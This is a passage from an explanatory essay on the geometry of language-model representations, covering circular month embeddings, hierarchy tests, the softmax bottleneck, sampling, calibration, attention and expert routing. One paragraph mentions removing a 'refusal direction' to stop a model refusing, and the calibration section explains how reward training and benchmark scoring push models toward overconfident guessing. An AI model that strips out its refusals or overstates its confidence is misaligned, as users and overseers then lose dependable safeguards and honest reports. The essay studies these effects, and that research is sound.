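We number the months from 0 to 11 and write *c*(*d*) for the table's entry for two months that are *d* apart. The entry does not depend on which month comes first, so *c*(*d*) = *c*(−*d*). Word2vec-style vectors consist of the table's leading eigenvectors, so we need to find those.

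One candidate gives month *j* the value cos(30°*j*), a wave that completes one cycle a year. Multiplying the table by this pattern gives month *i* the value

Σ *c*(*d*) cos(30°(*i* + *d*)) = cos(30°*i*) Σ *c*(*d*) cos(30°*d*) − sin(30°*i*) Σ *c*(*d*) sin(30°*d*)

where each sum runs over the twelve intervals. The last sum is zero, because *c*(*d*) is the same in both directions while the sine changes sign. What remains is the original pattern multiplied by λ = Σ *c*(*d*) cos(30°*d*), so the pattern is an eigenvector and λ is its eigenvalue. The same steps show that sin(30°*j*) is an eigenvector with the same λ.

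These two patterns, scaled equally, give month *j* the coordinates (cos 30°*j*, sin 30°*j*), which places the twelve months 30 degrees apart on a circle. In that plane, neighbouring months have a cosine similarity of 0.87, months three apart are perpendicular, and opposite months such as January and July have a cosine similarity of −1.

Waves that complete two, three or more cycles a year are eigenvectors too, but they matter less when co-occurrence falls off smoothly. If *c*(*d*) starts at 1 and halves with each month of separation, λ is 1.98 for one cycle a year, 0.98 for two and 0.61 for three. The faster waves bend the circle out of its plane. (A constant pattern has a larger eigenvalue still, but it disappears when researchers subtract the average month.)

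Real text comes close to the assumption. In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) found that the interval alone accounted for 87% of the variation between pairs of months in 17 million tokens of Wikipedia. The median step from one month to the next was 31 degrees in the main plane.

"May" is ambiguous because it is also a verb. Karkada and colleagues found that when a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the arrangement of a language model's hidden states for the months becomes more circular from layer to layer. Their theory deals with fixed word vectors, so it doesn't cover this effect of context.

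### Removing the sentences that mention two months

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle depends on months appearing together in text. They took a co-occurrence table for 25,000 words from English Wikipedia and emptied every cell for a pair of months, as if no sentence had ever mentioned two of them. With vectors of 1,000 dimensions, the months still formed a circle in the right order (the plot left out "May"), and the dot products between months came close to the deleted values.

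The information came from other words. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", while "beach" and "hurricane" occur more often with "August". The deletion affected only 144 of the table's 625 million cells and left every link between a month and a seasonal word intact. A few strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

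This makes it unlikely that the circle comes only from memorized lists of the months. The vectors reflect a yearly cycle that affects words across the vocabulary, but only because people write about different things in different seasons, such as skiing in winter.

### Timelines, maps, chords and stars

Years don't repeat, so their curve has two ends. Its components are also waves, and the slow ones are the largest. The first two trace an open loop, and the faster ones add ripples to it.

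The waves also explain why linear probes can recover places and dates. In 2024 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark used them to estimate the latitude and longitude of places, and the dates of events, from hidden states. A weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line, and more waves improve the fit. Karkada and colleagues prove that with *r* components, the squared error shrinks roughly as 1/*r* for a timeline and 1/√*r* for a map. Halving the error therefore takes about twice as many components for dates and four times as many for places. So a probe can predict latitude well even if the model represents places on a curved sheet, with no single straight axis for latitude.

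Storan and colleagues extend the theory to any symmetry, meaning any way of swapping words that leaves the co-occurrence table the same. Shifting every month by one is an example. Two examples from music are moving every chord up by the same interval and turning every chord upside down, which swaps major and minor. A table with both symmetries accounts for 82% of the variation among the 24 major and minor chords in 371 Bach chorales. The theory predicts that the major chords form one circle and the minor chords another, interleaved with it. The predicted and actual positions had an average cosine of 0.98.

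For stars and planets, the relevant symmetry is rotation of the sky. Earlier researchers had reported that language models place celestial objects on a sphere. Storan and colleagues found a more complicated shape in five of the seven models they examined, with components in groups of three, five and seven. These groups are the spherical counterparts of the waves that complete one, two and three cycles a year. Four astronomy books totalling only 131,000 tokens produced a blurrier version of the same pattern.

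### A mammal within the animals

A category such as "animal" can contain another, such as "mammal", though neither has a natural opposite or a place in a cycle. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) looked for this containment in the unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B, a small Google model. They took their categories from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns from general to specific.

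In their account, every animal word has the same dot product with the "animal" vector, so moving a hidden state along that vector makes all animal words more likely to the same degree. Whatever distinguishes mammals from other animals should not change this dot product, so the "mammal" vector minus the "animal" vector should be perpendicular to the "animal" vector. Their measurements across WordNet fit this prediction. The slides for their conference talk also present alternatives such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish as the corners of a solid figure.

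Golechha and Nandi objected in a 2024 post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, that such right angles appear practically everywhere. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues followed with a longer version, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*. They ran the original code on five nonsense categories of roughly a hundred unrelated objects each and got the same right angles. "Joy" was perpendicular to "sadness", although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Even the random vectors of an untrained model produced the same right angles.

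One explanation for the right angles between concept vectors is the number of dimensions, combined with a step called whitening. Random directions in 2,048 dimensions are already nearly perpendicular. Whitening rescales the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction, which pushes them closer to right angles.

Golechha and colleagues illustrate the problem with six tokens, *a* to *f*, whose vectors have length 1 and are all perpendicular. Call *a*, *b* and *c* "bleggs", and call *a* a "lant", which is a kind of blegg. If a category's vector is the average of its members, "blegg" is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0, 0, 0) and "lant" is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). "Lant" minus "blegg" is (⅔, −⅓, −⅓, 0, 0, 0), and its dot product with "blegg" is zero. The made-up hierarchy passes the test. (Golechha and colleagues add the members' vectors instead of averaging them. That would give −2, but the average is the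 version that fits Park and colleagues' account.)

The right angle disappears when a category is paired with the wrong parent, but this happens in the nonsense example as well as in Gemma, so the test does not distinguish the two. If *d*, *e* and *f* are "rubes", then "lant" minus "rube" has a cosine of −0.5 with "rube". Lee and colleagues point out that this comparison is close to trivial, since almost any vector minus an unrelated one will point away from the unrelated one.

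Perpendicular directions are therefore poor evidence that a model has learned a hierarchy. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) offers better evidence. Nava and Wyart observe that words close together on the WordNet tree tend to occur together more often. If "bird", "fish", "flower" and "tree" each have a co-occurrence value of 1 with themselves, 0.5 with the other word in their category, and 0.1 with the words in the other category, these values form a matrix. The pattern (1, 1, −1, −1), which separates animals from plants, has an eigenvalue of 1.3 in this matrix, while the pattern (1, −1, 0, 0), which separates "bird" from "fish", has an eigenvalue of 0.5. Nava and Wyart prove that broad divisions have larger eigenvalues than finer ones in any regular tree where co-occurrence falls with distance.

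They then sampled thousands of 15-word trees from WordNet. The leading patterns in word2vec-style vectors and in Gemma's unembedding vectors matched the prediction much better with the true labels than with shuffled ones. A nonsense hierarchy is in effect a shuffled one, so this test can distinguish real categories from invented ones, and it worked with and without whitening. Vectors built purely from the theory also reproduced Park and colleagues' near-right angles. The geometry does seem to contain the hierarchy, but word statistics are enough to produce it.

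### Regions and their overlaps

A vector for "mammal" doesn't by itself settle whether a whale is one. That takes a boundary. Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, gives each attribute a direction and a threshold, so that everything beyond the threshold has the attribute. A concept is the region where all its attributes hold. If birds are things that fly, have feathers and lay eggs, then adding "can hunt" marks out a smaller region inside it, for eagles. (Penguins show the weakness of such definitions.)

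The "meet" of two concepts is the region that satisfies the attributes of both, and their "join" is the smallest concept that covers both. A set of concepts in which any two have a meet and a join forms a lattice.

Xiong tested this on three models with seven to eight billion parameters. Directions and thresholds recovered objects' attributes with F1 scores (which combine missed cases and false alarms) of about 70% to 83%, compared with 45% to 50% for random directions. GPT-4o supplied the answers counted as correct, so these scores partly measure agreement between language models. The test of which concepts contain which took its answers from WordNet instead. The best score on that test was 77%, for animals, compared with 67% for a simpler method based on averages.

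The scores are better evidence than the lattice, because Xiong's proof shows that any yes-or-no table of objects and attributes produces a lattice, even a table of nonsense. The join of "dog" and "wolf" sensibly includes "canine" and "predator", but some other combinations are doubtful. For example, the meet of "horse" and "zebra" includes "pony", "stallion" and "mare", even though none of these is a zebra.

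### Which changes of coordinates matter

The dispute about right angles was partly about whitening, a change of coordinates. Yao and colleagues argue that anyone making a claim about a model's geometry should specify which changes of coordinates would leave the claim true.

Attention, for example, sets how much information moves between tokens using the dot product of one token's "query" vector with another's "key" vector. Suppose a query is (2, 1) and two keys are (1, 2) and (2, −1). The scores are 4 and 3, and the keys are perpendicular. The rescaling that Steck and colleagues applied to film vectors works here too. Halving the first coordinate of every query and doubling the first coordinate of every key gives (1, 1) for the query and (2, 2) and (4, −1) for the keys. The scores stay the same, but the cosine between the keys rises from 0 to 0.51.

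A developer could build this change into the parameters without altering the model's output for any prompt. Whether two keys are perpendicular therefore depends on how the model is written down, not on what it computes. Many models encode position in a way that restricts such changes without ruling them all out. The change doesn't affect the main hidden states, so this particular objection doesn't apply to angles there.

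Some geometric claims hold under more transformations of a space than others. Stretching a space in one direction preserves which points lie on a common line or plane, but it generally changes angles and lengths. Angles are preserved only by rotations, reflections, shifts of the whole space and uniform scaling, and lengths only by the first three. Stretching the plane of the months in one direction would turn their circle into an ellipse. December would still lie between November and January, but neighbouring months would no longer all be 30 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.87.

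One can apply the same rescaling to the unembedding vectors that Park and colleagues studied, so whether "joy" and "sadness" are perpendicular or opposed depends on the choice of coordinates. Anyone who claims either has to justify that choice.

### Direction, region or curve

Treating a concept as a direction works best for something a text can have more or less of, such as a gloomy tone. It also explains why adding a vector can change a model's output. But it leaves open whether the direction is the one that stores the feature or the one that detects it, and whether the vector's length matters. Yao and colleagues give the example of a well-known study in which researchers made a model refuse requests by adding a vector to its hidden states, and stopped it refusing by removing that vector's direction. The vector's length matters for the addition but not for the removal, so the two experiments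 support slightly different claims about a "refusal direction".

Membership suits a region better, because the region for "whale" can lie inside the region for "mammal" without the reverse being true.

Treating a concept as a region also allows its representation to vary with context. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) put about 1,000 words into prompts that drew attention to aspects of their meaning, such as sensory properties or the feelings they evoke. They measured how far each word's hidden state moved from its position in a neutral prompt. No single direction accounted for more than 15% of the variation in these movements, and abstract words moved in more varied directions than concrete ones. A concept in a model is therefore more like a cloud of points than a single fixed vector, though the cloud need not have flat sides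 like Xiong's regions.

A curve is the natural way to describe a family of concepts whose members have an order or distances between them, as months and years do. Each member is a point on the curve.

The same set of vectors can be described in terms of a direction, a region and a curve. On the circle of months, the direction that points to July has a cosine of 1 with July, 0.87 with June and August, and 0.5 with May and September. A threshold of 0.8 therefore selects June, July and August, so the direction and the threshold together define the northern summer as a region of the circle. Testing whether a model uses that region to produce its output requires interventions.

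## How the next token is chosen

Two short formulas govern the last step of the computation. If *h* is the last hidden state and *u* is a token's unembedding vector, the token's logit *z* is:

z = u · h

Softmax then gives the token this probability:

P(token) = e^z / (the sum of e^z over all tokens)

Raising e to the power of each logit makes every value positive, and dividing by the total makes them add up to 1. Only differences between logits affect the probabilities, so a token whose logit is 3 higher than another's is about 20 times as probable (e³ ≈ 20.1), whatever the other logits are.

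### Dot product against distance

Suppose a model has read "A whale is a" and its vocabulary has three tokens. The vectors below are invented, and *h* is (2, 1).

| Token | u | Logit | Probability | Distance from h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mammal | (3, 0) | 6 | 93.6% | 1.41 |
| fish | (1, 1) | 3 | 4.7% | 1.00 |
| boat | (0, 2) | 2 | 1.7% | 2.24 |

"Mammal" wins easily, although "fish" is closer to *h* by distance and also by angle (a cosine of 0.95 against 0.89). "Mammal" wins because its vector is long, as this identity shows:

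u · h = ½(|u|² + |h|² − |u − h|²)

For "mammal" this gives ½(9 + 5 − 2) = 6, and for "fish" ½(2 + 5 − 1) = 3. The length of *h* is the same for every token, so it can't affect the ranking. If every *u* also had the same length, picking the token with the highest logit would always mean picking the one nearest to *h*. When the lengths differ, a longer *u* gives a higher logit at the same distance from *h*.

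The top token is the one with the smallest value of |u − h|² − |u|². This value is −7 for "mammal", −1 for "fish" and 1 for "boat". A Laguerre diagram divides a space into flat-sided regions by assigning each point to the centre with the smallest squared distance minus a weight. *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Ma and Wolfinger, 2026) describes the output layer this way, with one region per token. (It puts the centres at ½*u* and adjusts the weights to match, which gives the same regions.) The paper proposes calling each region a concept. This would tie a model's concepts to its list of tokens, so a word like "Trägheit", which takes three tokens, would have no region of its own.

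It is less clear how much the lengths vary in practice. *Stolen Probability* (Demeter, Kimmel and Downey, 2020) found that the lengths varied widely in small language models, while the angles fell within a narrow range. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) suggests that the vectors in large models have nearly equal lengths, based on evidence from Pythia, a family of open models.

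The choice of coordinates affects which token is nearest, as well as the angles between these vectors. Subtracting the same vector from every *u* changes all the logits by the same amount, so the probabilities stay the same, an invariance that Xiong also uses. Subtracting (1, 0) in the whale example gives (2, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 2). The logits become 4, 1 and 0, and "mammal" still has a probability of 93.6%, but it is now also the nearest token, at a distance of 1 against 2 for "fish". The model actually compares dot products, though the sceptic's premise that it selects its outputs by nearness is acceptable shorthand.

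### The softmax bottleneck

If we add a fourth token whose vector is the average of the other three, (1.33, 1), its logit is always the average of theirs, here 3.67. It ranks second in this example, but no value of *h* can put it first, because an average can't exceed the largest of the numbers averaged. Its probability can't exceed 25%, which it reaches only when all four logits are equal. So even if the token followed some phrase 90% of the time in the training text, the model could not give it that probability.

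The same problem affects any token whose vector lies inside the triangle formed by the others. Demeter and colleagues proved that, in any number of dimensions, at least one token on the outside always outranks a token on the inside.

The underlying problem is that *h* has too few dimensions. Its two coordinates can give three tokens any probabilities above zero, because the first two probabilities determine the third, but four tokens would need three coordinates. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez, 2022) shows that in two dimensions only 12 of the 24 possible rankings of four tokens can occur. Moving the fourth token out of the triangle would let it come first but would make some other ranking impossible.

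Real models have a few thousand dimensions and often have vocabularies of more than 100,000 tokens. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) named the problem and proposed that natural language needs more dimensions than models had at the time.

Later evidence suggests that this limit on what a model can express has little effect on large models. Grivas and colleagues checked seven language models and 143 translation models for tokens that the model can never rank as most likely. They found none in the language models and some in 13 of the translation models, most of them rare or garbled. *Why do small language models underperform?* (2024) found that the output layer may hold back small models but is not a major limit on larger ones. *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* (Basri and Jacobs, 2026) proves that even a random output layer can give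 accurate probabilities to a fairly large number of the most likely tokens.

*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) tested the limit more directly by comparing the Pythia models' probabilities with the frequencies in their training text. Freely adjusted vectors with 2,560 dimensions could reproduce the frequencies for about 84,000 pieces of text much better than any of the trained models did, so the bottleneck doesn't explain most of the models' errors on this sample. It is not yet known whether this holds for the roughly 300 billion predictions a model makes in training.

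The bottleneck may do more harm during training. To improve the earlier layers, the training program must send a correction for every token's logit back through the output layer, which has far fewer dimensions than there are tokens. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) reports that 95–99% of the correction's length is lost there in models such as Llama 3 and Qwen 3. The lost and surviving parts are perpendicular, so by Pythagoras's theorem the surviving part still has 14–31% of the original length, rather than 1–5%.

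Their training experiments are more persuasive. They trained eight models with the same internal layers but output layers of between 32 and 4,096 dimensions. The widest matched the final performance of the narrowest after a sixteenth of the training text. They also invented a trivial language in which every text repeats a single token. Two dimensions are enough for this in principle, because the unembedding vectors can be placed on a circle, where none lies inside the polygon formed by the others. Yet a model with 576 dimensions failed to learn the language properly when the vocabulary had 131,072 tokens. Current models can probably express the predictions they need, but the narrow output layer seems to make those predictions harder to learn.

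### Picking a token from the probabilities

In greedy decoding, the program always picks the most probable token. Programs that instead draw a token at random usually adjust the probabilities first, using one or more settings.

Temperature divides every logit by a number *T* before softmax. At *T* = 2, the logits in the whale example become 3, 1.5 and 1, and the probabilities become 73.6% for "mammal", 16.4% for "fish" and 10.0% for "boat". At *T* = 0.5, "mammal" gets 99.7%. Temperature never changes the ranking of the tokens by probability. As it approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding, and at very high temperatures all tokens become about equally likely.

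Top-*k* sampling keeps only the *k* most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. With *k* = 2 (and a temperature of 1), "boat" is removed and the probability of "mammal" rises to 95.3%. Top-*p* sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds *p*, so the size of the set varies with the context. With *p* = 0.9, the set here contains only "mammal", but for a more open-ended sentence it might contain dozens of tokens.

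These cut-offs are useful because softmax gives every token a probability above zero. If 100,000 absurd tokens each have a probability of one in ten million, their combined probability is 1%. A 100-token response then has a 63% chance of including at least one.

### Selection by stored examples

In 2019, Urvashi Khandelwal and colleagues introduced a language model that chooses the next token at least partly by nearness. They ran an ordinary model over its training text and saved the hidden state at each position together with the token that came next. To continue a new text, their system finds the saved hidden states nearest to the current one. Each of these adds a weight of e^(−d²) to the token saved with it, where *d* is its distance from the current state.

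Suppose the three nearest saved states have squared distances of 1, 1 and 2, and the tokens that followed them were "mammal", "mammal" and "fish". The votes give "mammal" 84.5% and "fish" 15.5%. The system then mixes the votes with the ordinary model's probabilities. If the votes get a weight of one quarter, "mammal" ends up with 91.3%, "fish" with 7.4% and "boat" with 1.3%. This method improved predictions of unseen text without further training.

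An ordinary language model has no such store of examples, and anything it retains from its training text is in its parameters. It compares *h* with one vector per token, not one per passage. Even in Khandelwal's system, a trained network computes the hidden states and so determines which passages count as near.

### Forecast, belief or policy

A probability of 93.6% for "mammal" has at least three possible readings.

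One reading is that the probability is a forecast of text. A 94% probability for "mammal" then means that about 94% of texts that begin "A whale is a" continue with "mammal". On this reading, a model trained only on old whaling stories might be right to put "fish" first. Pretraining supports this reading, because the loss is lowest when each probability equals the token's frequency after the same words in the training text. Izzo found that the Pythia models matched these frequencies almost perfectly for 20% of a sample balanced by length and by how often each text occurred, but differed widely from them in many other cases. When a prompt never occurred in the training text, there is no frequency to match, so the model has to generalise.

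The probability can also be read as a degree of belief, or credence, that whales are mammals. Unlike the forecast, a credence is about whales rather than texts.

After post-training, the probability can also be part of a policy, meaning a rule for how often to give each answer. Suppose answer A has a 70% chance of being right and answer B has 30%. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one earns nothing, always answering A earns 0.7 points on average. Answering A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time earns only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Training on such rewards pushes the probability of A towards 100%, even though A still has a 70% chance of being right. Most benchmarks also give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model scores better by guessing than by giving that answer (Kalai and others, cited in Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026, *Calibration as a First-Class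 Criterion in LLM Evaluation*).

### Keeling and Street's objection

Researchers often measure how "confident" a model is in a claim by its token probabilities. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, object that credences concern propositions rather than tokens, and that nobody has a good rule for deriving credences from token probabilities.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model responds to "Is a whale a mammal?" with "Yes" (60%), "Absolutely" (10%), "No" (10%), "Probably" (12%) or something irrelevant (8%). Keeling and Street consider three rules for working out its credence:

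| Rule | Credence | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Yes" | 60% | ignores "Absolutely" |
| Total for all affirmative tokens | 70% | credences for and against add up to only 80% |
| Affirmative total divided by affirmative and negative totals | 87.5% | ignores "Probably" |

They see no obvious way to include "Probably", which already expresses a degree of confidence and also has a probability of its own. Rephrasing the question as "Is it true that a whale is a mammal?" can change all the probabilities, though the proposition stays the same.

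The other common methods have problems too. Researchers can ask the model how confident it is, but it samples that answer like any other and may give a different one next time. They can also ask the same question 100 times and count the answers, but the count depends on the temperature and on any cut-off. Keeling and Street accept that a temperature of 1 with no cut-off is a reasonable default, because it preserves the probabilities learned in training. They still object that nobody has explained why the count should track a credence. They conclude that models plausibly have credences, but that the evidence is inconclusive and the measurements might be wrong even if they do.

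Millière and Buckner may overstate the gap between tokens and propositions when they call it intractable. The objection shows that no simple formula equates a token probability with a credence, but the probability could still be evidence of one, as a shaky voice is evidence of doubt.

### What calibration adds

A model is calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%, and likewise at every other level. Both token probabilities and the confidence a model states in words can be calibrated in this sense.

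In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of synonyms by sampling 50 responses to each question at a temperature of 1 and grouping them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same answer. They measured the model's confidence as the share of responses in the largest group. In more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, nearly all the pretrained models that answered directly were well calibrated, including the small ones.

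Nakkiran and colleagues also explain why pretraining would make a model calibrated. If a model is right only 60% of the time when its confidence is 70%, slightly lowering the probability of its most likely answers would reduce its loss. Pretraining should already have made such an easy improvement, but the model can make it only if it has information, before writing the first token, about which answer it will probably give. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no improvement of this kind is possible. The claim that pretraining finds these improvements is partly conjecture, but their experiments support it. For example, they trained small add-ons to predict models' answers from the question alone, and the models whose answers were easier to predict were also better calibrated.

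This supplies much of the explanation that Keeling and Street said was missing, though it links the count of answers to accuracy rather than credence. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that the pretrained version of Llama 2 was well calibrated on individual paraphrases of a question, while the chat version was more sensitive to wording.

Calibration doesn't show whether the probability is a belief or a forecast. Texts usually give the right answer to a trivia question, so an accurate forecast of text will also be roughly calibrated about the facts. A better test would use questions on which most texts repeat the same mistake. Calibration is also a property of a set of answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a model that always reports 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish its right answers from its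 wrong ones.

Post-training often damages calibration, as expected on the policy reading. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of a seven-billion-parameter model from Mistral. The pretrained version and a version trained further on example responses were fairly well calibrated, but a version also trained on preferences was much worse calibrated. Step-by-step reasoning made pretrained models underconfident on school mathematics. Their most common answer was nearly always right, but they gave it less often than its accuracy justified.

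Chatbot users generally see only the confidence that a model states in words, and the results for this are mixed:

- *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence on average but was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the standard version of the test and mildly overconfident on the version that buried the evidence.
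- *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked 15 models 200 questions. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Two models got better scores for their stated confidence than the human tester, while several did worse than a baseline that guessed at random and reported its confidence accordingly.
- *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.94 between stated confidence and accuracy for five reasoning models, and only 0.48 for the other models.

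The last result and the finding that step-by-step reasoning breaks calibration can both be true, because one study counted how often sampled answers agreed and the other used the confidence that models stated. A model can also be overconfident and still have a high correlation. If it overstated every figure by 15 points, the correlation would still be perfect.

Developers seldom publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in the nine recent model reports they examined, which included those for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

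Training can improve poor calibration. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) describes training a model to state its confidence more accurately. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy fell from 38.3 to 4.9 percentage points, while its accuracy rose only from 34.5% to 35.8%. The paper interprets this as the model learning to put into words information it already had. But Keeling and Street cite an earlier warning that a model could be calibrated just by imitating a well-calibrated person. Telling these explanations apart would require examining the hidden states that produce the stated confidence.

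## Routing and computation between input and output

A sceptic can accept that a model's vectors contain information about whales and months and still say that the model only routes, sending each input to whichever output scores highest. In research on these models, "routing" means either moving information from one token to another, as attention does, or choosing which parts of a network process a token, as in mixture-of-experts models. People also use it loosely for any mapping from inputs to outputs.

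### Attention

Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head multiplies every token's hidden state by three learned matrices, giving the token a query, a key and a value. The current token's query and an earlier token's key determine how much of the earlier token's value the head copies.

If *q* is the current token's query, and *k*ⱼ and *v*ⱼ are the key and value of token *j*, the weight of token *j* is

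aⱼ = e^(q · kⱼ / √d) / (the sum of the same expression over all available tokens)

and the head's output is a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … Here *d* is the number of coordinates in a key. The available tokens are the current one and those before it.

For example, suppose a head collects adjectives, and the model is processing "whale" in "the blue whale". With *d* = 4 and made-up numbers:

| Token | q · k | Divided by √d | Weight | Value |
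|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 0 | 4.2% | (0, 0) |
| blue | 6 | 3 | 84.4% | (5, 0) |
| whale | 2 | 1 | 11.4% | (0, 5) |

The output is (4.22, 0.57), which comes mostly from "blue". The model multiplies it by one more matrix and adds the result to the hidden state for "whale".

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe attention heads as routers that move information between tokens, while the small network that follows attention in each layer can detect combinations of features. For example, a unit could add the strengths of "Golden Gate" and "bridge", subtract 1.5, and output zero if the result is negative. It outputs 0.5 when both features have strength 1, and zero when only one is present. When the output is 0.5, the network can then add a vector for "in San Francisco", a fact that no earlier token supplied. These small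 networks contain more than two thirds of a typical model's parameters.

### Mixtures of experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer has many of these small networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. This lets developers add parameters without adding much computation per token. In the usual design, a router stores one vector *w* for each expert and scores the expert by the dot product *w* · *h*, where *h* is the token's hidden state. It keeps the *k* experts with the highest scores and turns those scores into weights with softmax. The layer's output is the weighted sum of the chosen experts' outputs for *h*.

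If *k* is 2 and four experts score 3, 2, 0 and −1, the first gets a weight of 73.1%, the second gets 26.9%, and the others don't run. The router makes a new choice for every token at every layer, so no expert handles a whole question.

Some researchers have reported experts that specialise roughly as the name suggests, with one for biology and another for law, say, while others found that experts mostly respond to surface grammar. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) argues that experts perform narrower tasks, such as handling words that join clauses ("and" and "or", for example) or handling patent and legal citations. Experts in early layers tend to deal with word forms, those in the middle with syntax, deeper ones with subject knowledge, and the last ones with formatting.

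*RouterInterp* (2026) found a less tidy division of work among experts. The features that best predict an expert's use fell into many groups with unrelated meanings, which would be unexpected if each expert had a single speciality. Predictions of the router's choices also generally got worse when they used fewer features. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) reports a "standing committee" of experts that models use whatever the subject. These findings are partly compatible with experts having specialities, since an expert in words like "and" and "or" would be used for every subject. But they suggest that a short label rarely covers everything an expert does.

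The router's choice also depends on context. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026), 86% of the experts a token went through changed when its context did. These experts were unusually simple, so the figure may not apply to ordinary models. Whether the router scores experts by angle or by dot product seems to matter less. *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) compared the two methods in models with 256 experts and found similar specialisation with both. The training recipe affected specialisation more.

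### Shea's distinction

In the loose sense, every system that gives answers is a router. A calculator maps "55 + 71" to "126", and so does a printed table of sums. A language model also maps inputs to outputs, but that would be true whether it worked more like the table or more like the calculator.

The philosopher Nicholas Shea (2021) draws a more useful distinction in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*. A computation is content-specific if it is reliable only because of the particular things it is about. Someone who infers "Fido barks" directly from "Fido is a dog" relies on a fact about dogs, and the same step would not help them reason about parrots. Shea suggests that the step from "whale" to "mammal" may be built into people's concepts in the same way.

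A computation is non-content-specific if it works the same way whatever it is about. For example, the inference from "all sparrows fly" and "Abe is a sparrow" to "Abe flies" works just as well for robins or meerkats. Shea argues that human concepts take part in both kinds of computation, so a content-specific step does not show that a system lacks concepts.

Whether a computation counts as content-specific depends on the level of description. Every attention head applies the same formula to every input, so at the level of arithmetic, all of a model's computation would be non-content-specific. Shea applies the distinction one level up, to the patterns of activity that represent sparrows or dogs. At that level, whether a given step is content-specific is an empirical question.

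### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could have memorized a similar sentence, or worked out that the state is Texas and then recalled its capital.

The researchers built a substitute for the model in which 30 million features, many of them interpretable, replace the units of the small networks. They then traced which features influenced which others on this prompt. The resulting diagram had these main steps:

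1. "Dallas" activates features for Texas.
2. "Capital" activates features that promote the name of a capital city.
3. The two sets of features together promote "Austin".

There was also a shortcut that bypassed Texas.

The diagram describes a substitute model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. The researchers tested it by changing features in Claude itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but barely affected the features for naming a capital, and Claude named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made Claude give answers that weren't capitals.

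In the most convincing test, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and inserted California features taken from a prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". It must have used the state as an intermediate step, because the prompt still contained "Dallas" and a memorized link from "Dallas" to "Austin" would still have produced "Austin".

Each step is still content-specific by Shea's definition. The fact that Dallas is in Texas doesn't help locate Oakland, and the model has to learn each state's capital separately. But it can combine these facts, because the step that finds the capital can take different states as input from the previous step.

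Lindsey and colleagues found something similar when Claude gave the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They could replace the operation (opposite or synonym), the word or the language without changing the other two. Features for "synonym" from an English prompt also produced synonyms in French and Chinese, but only at several times their normal strength.

Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are successes. The method takes the attention weights from the original model as given, so it can show what the model does with the information that attention moves, but not why attention moves it.

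### Rhymes chosen in advance

Claude 3.5 Haiku also wrote a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it" and whose second is "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. This suggests that the model did not leave finding a rhyme until the end of the line.

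When they suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model ended the line with "habit" and changed the words leading up to it. They also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and 70% of the new lines ended with the inserted word. In the case they tested in detail, the same kind of intervention had no effect at any other position. They found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their method missed some features.

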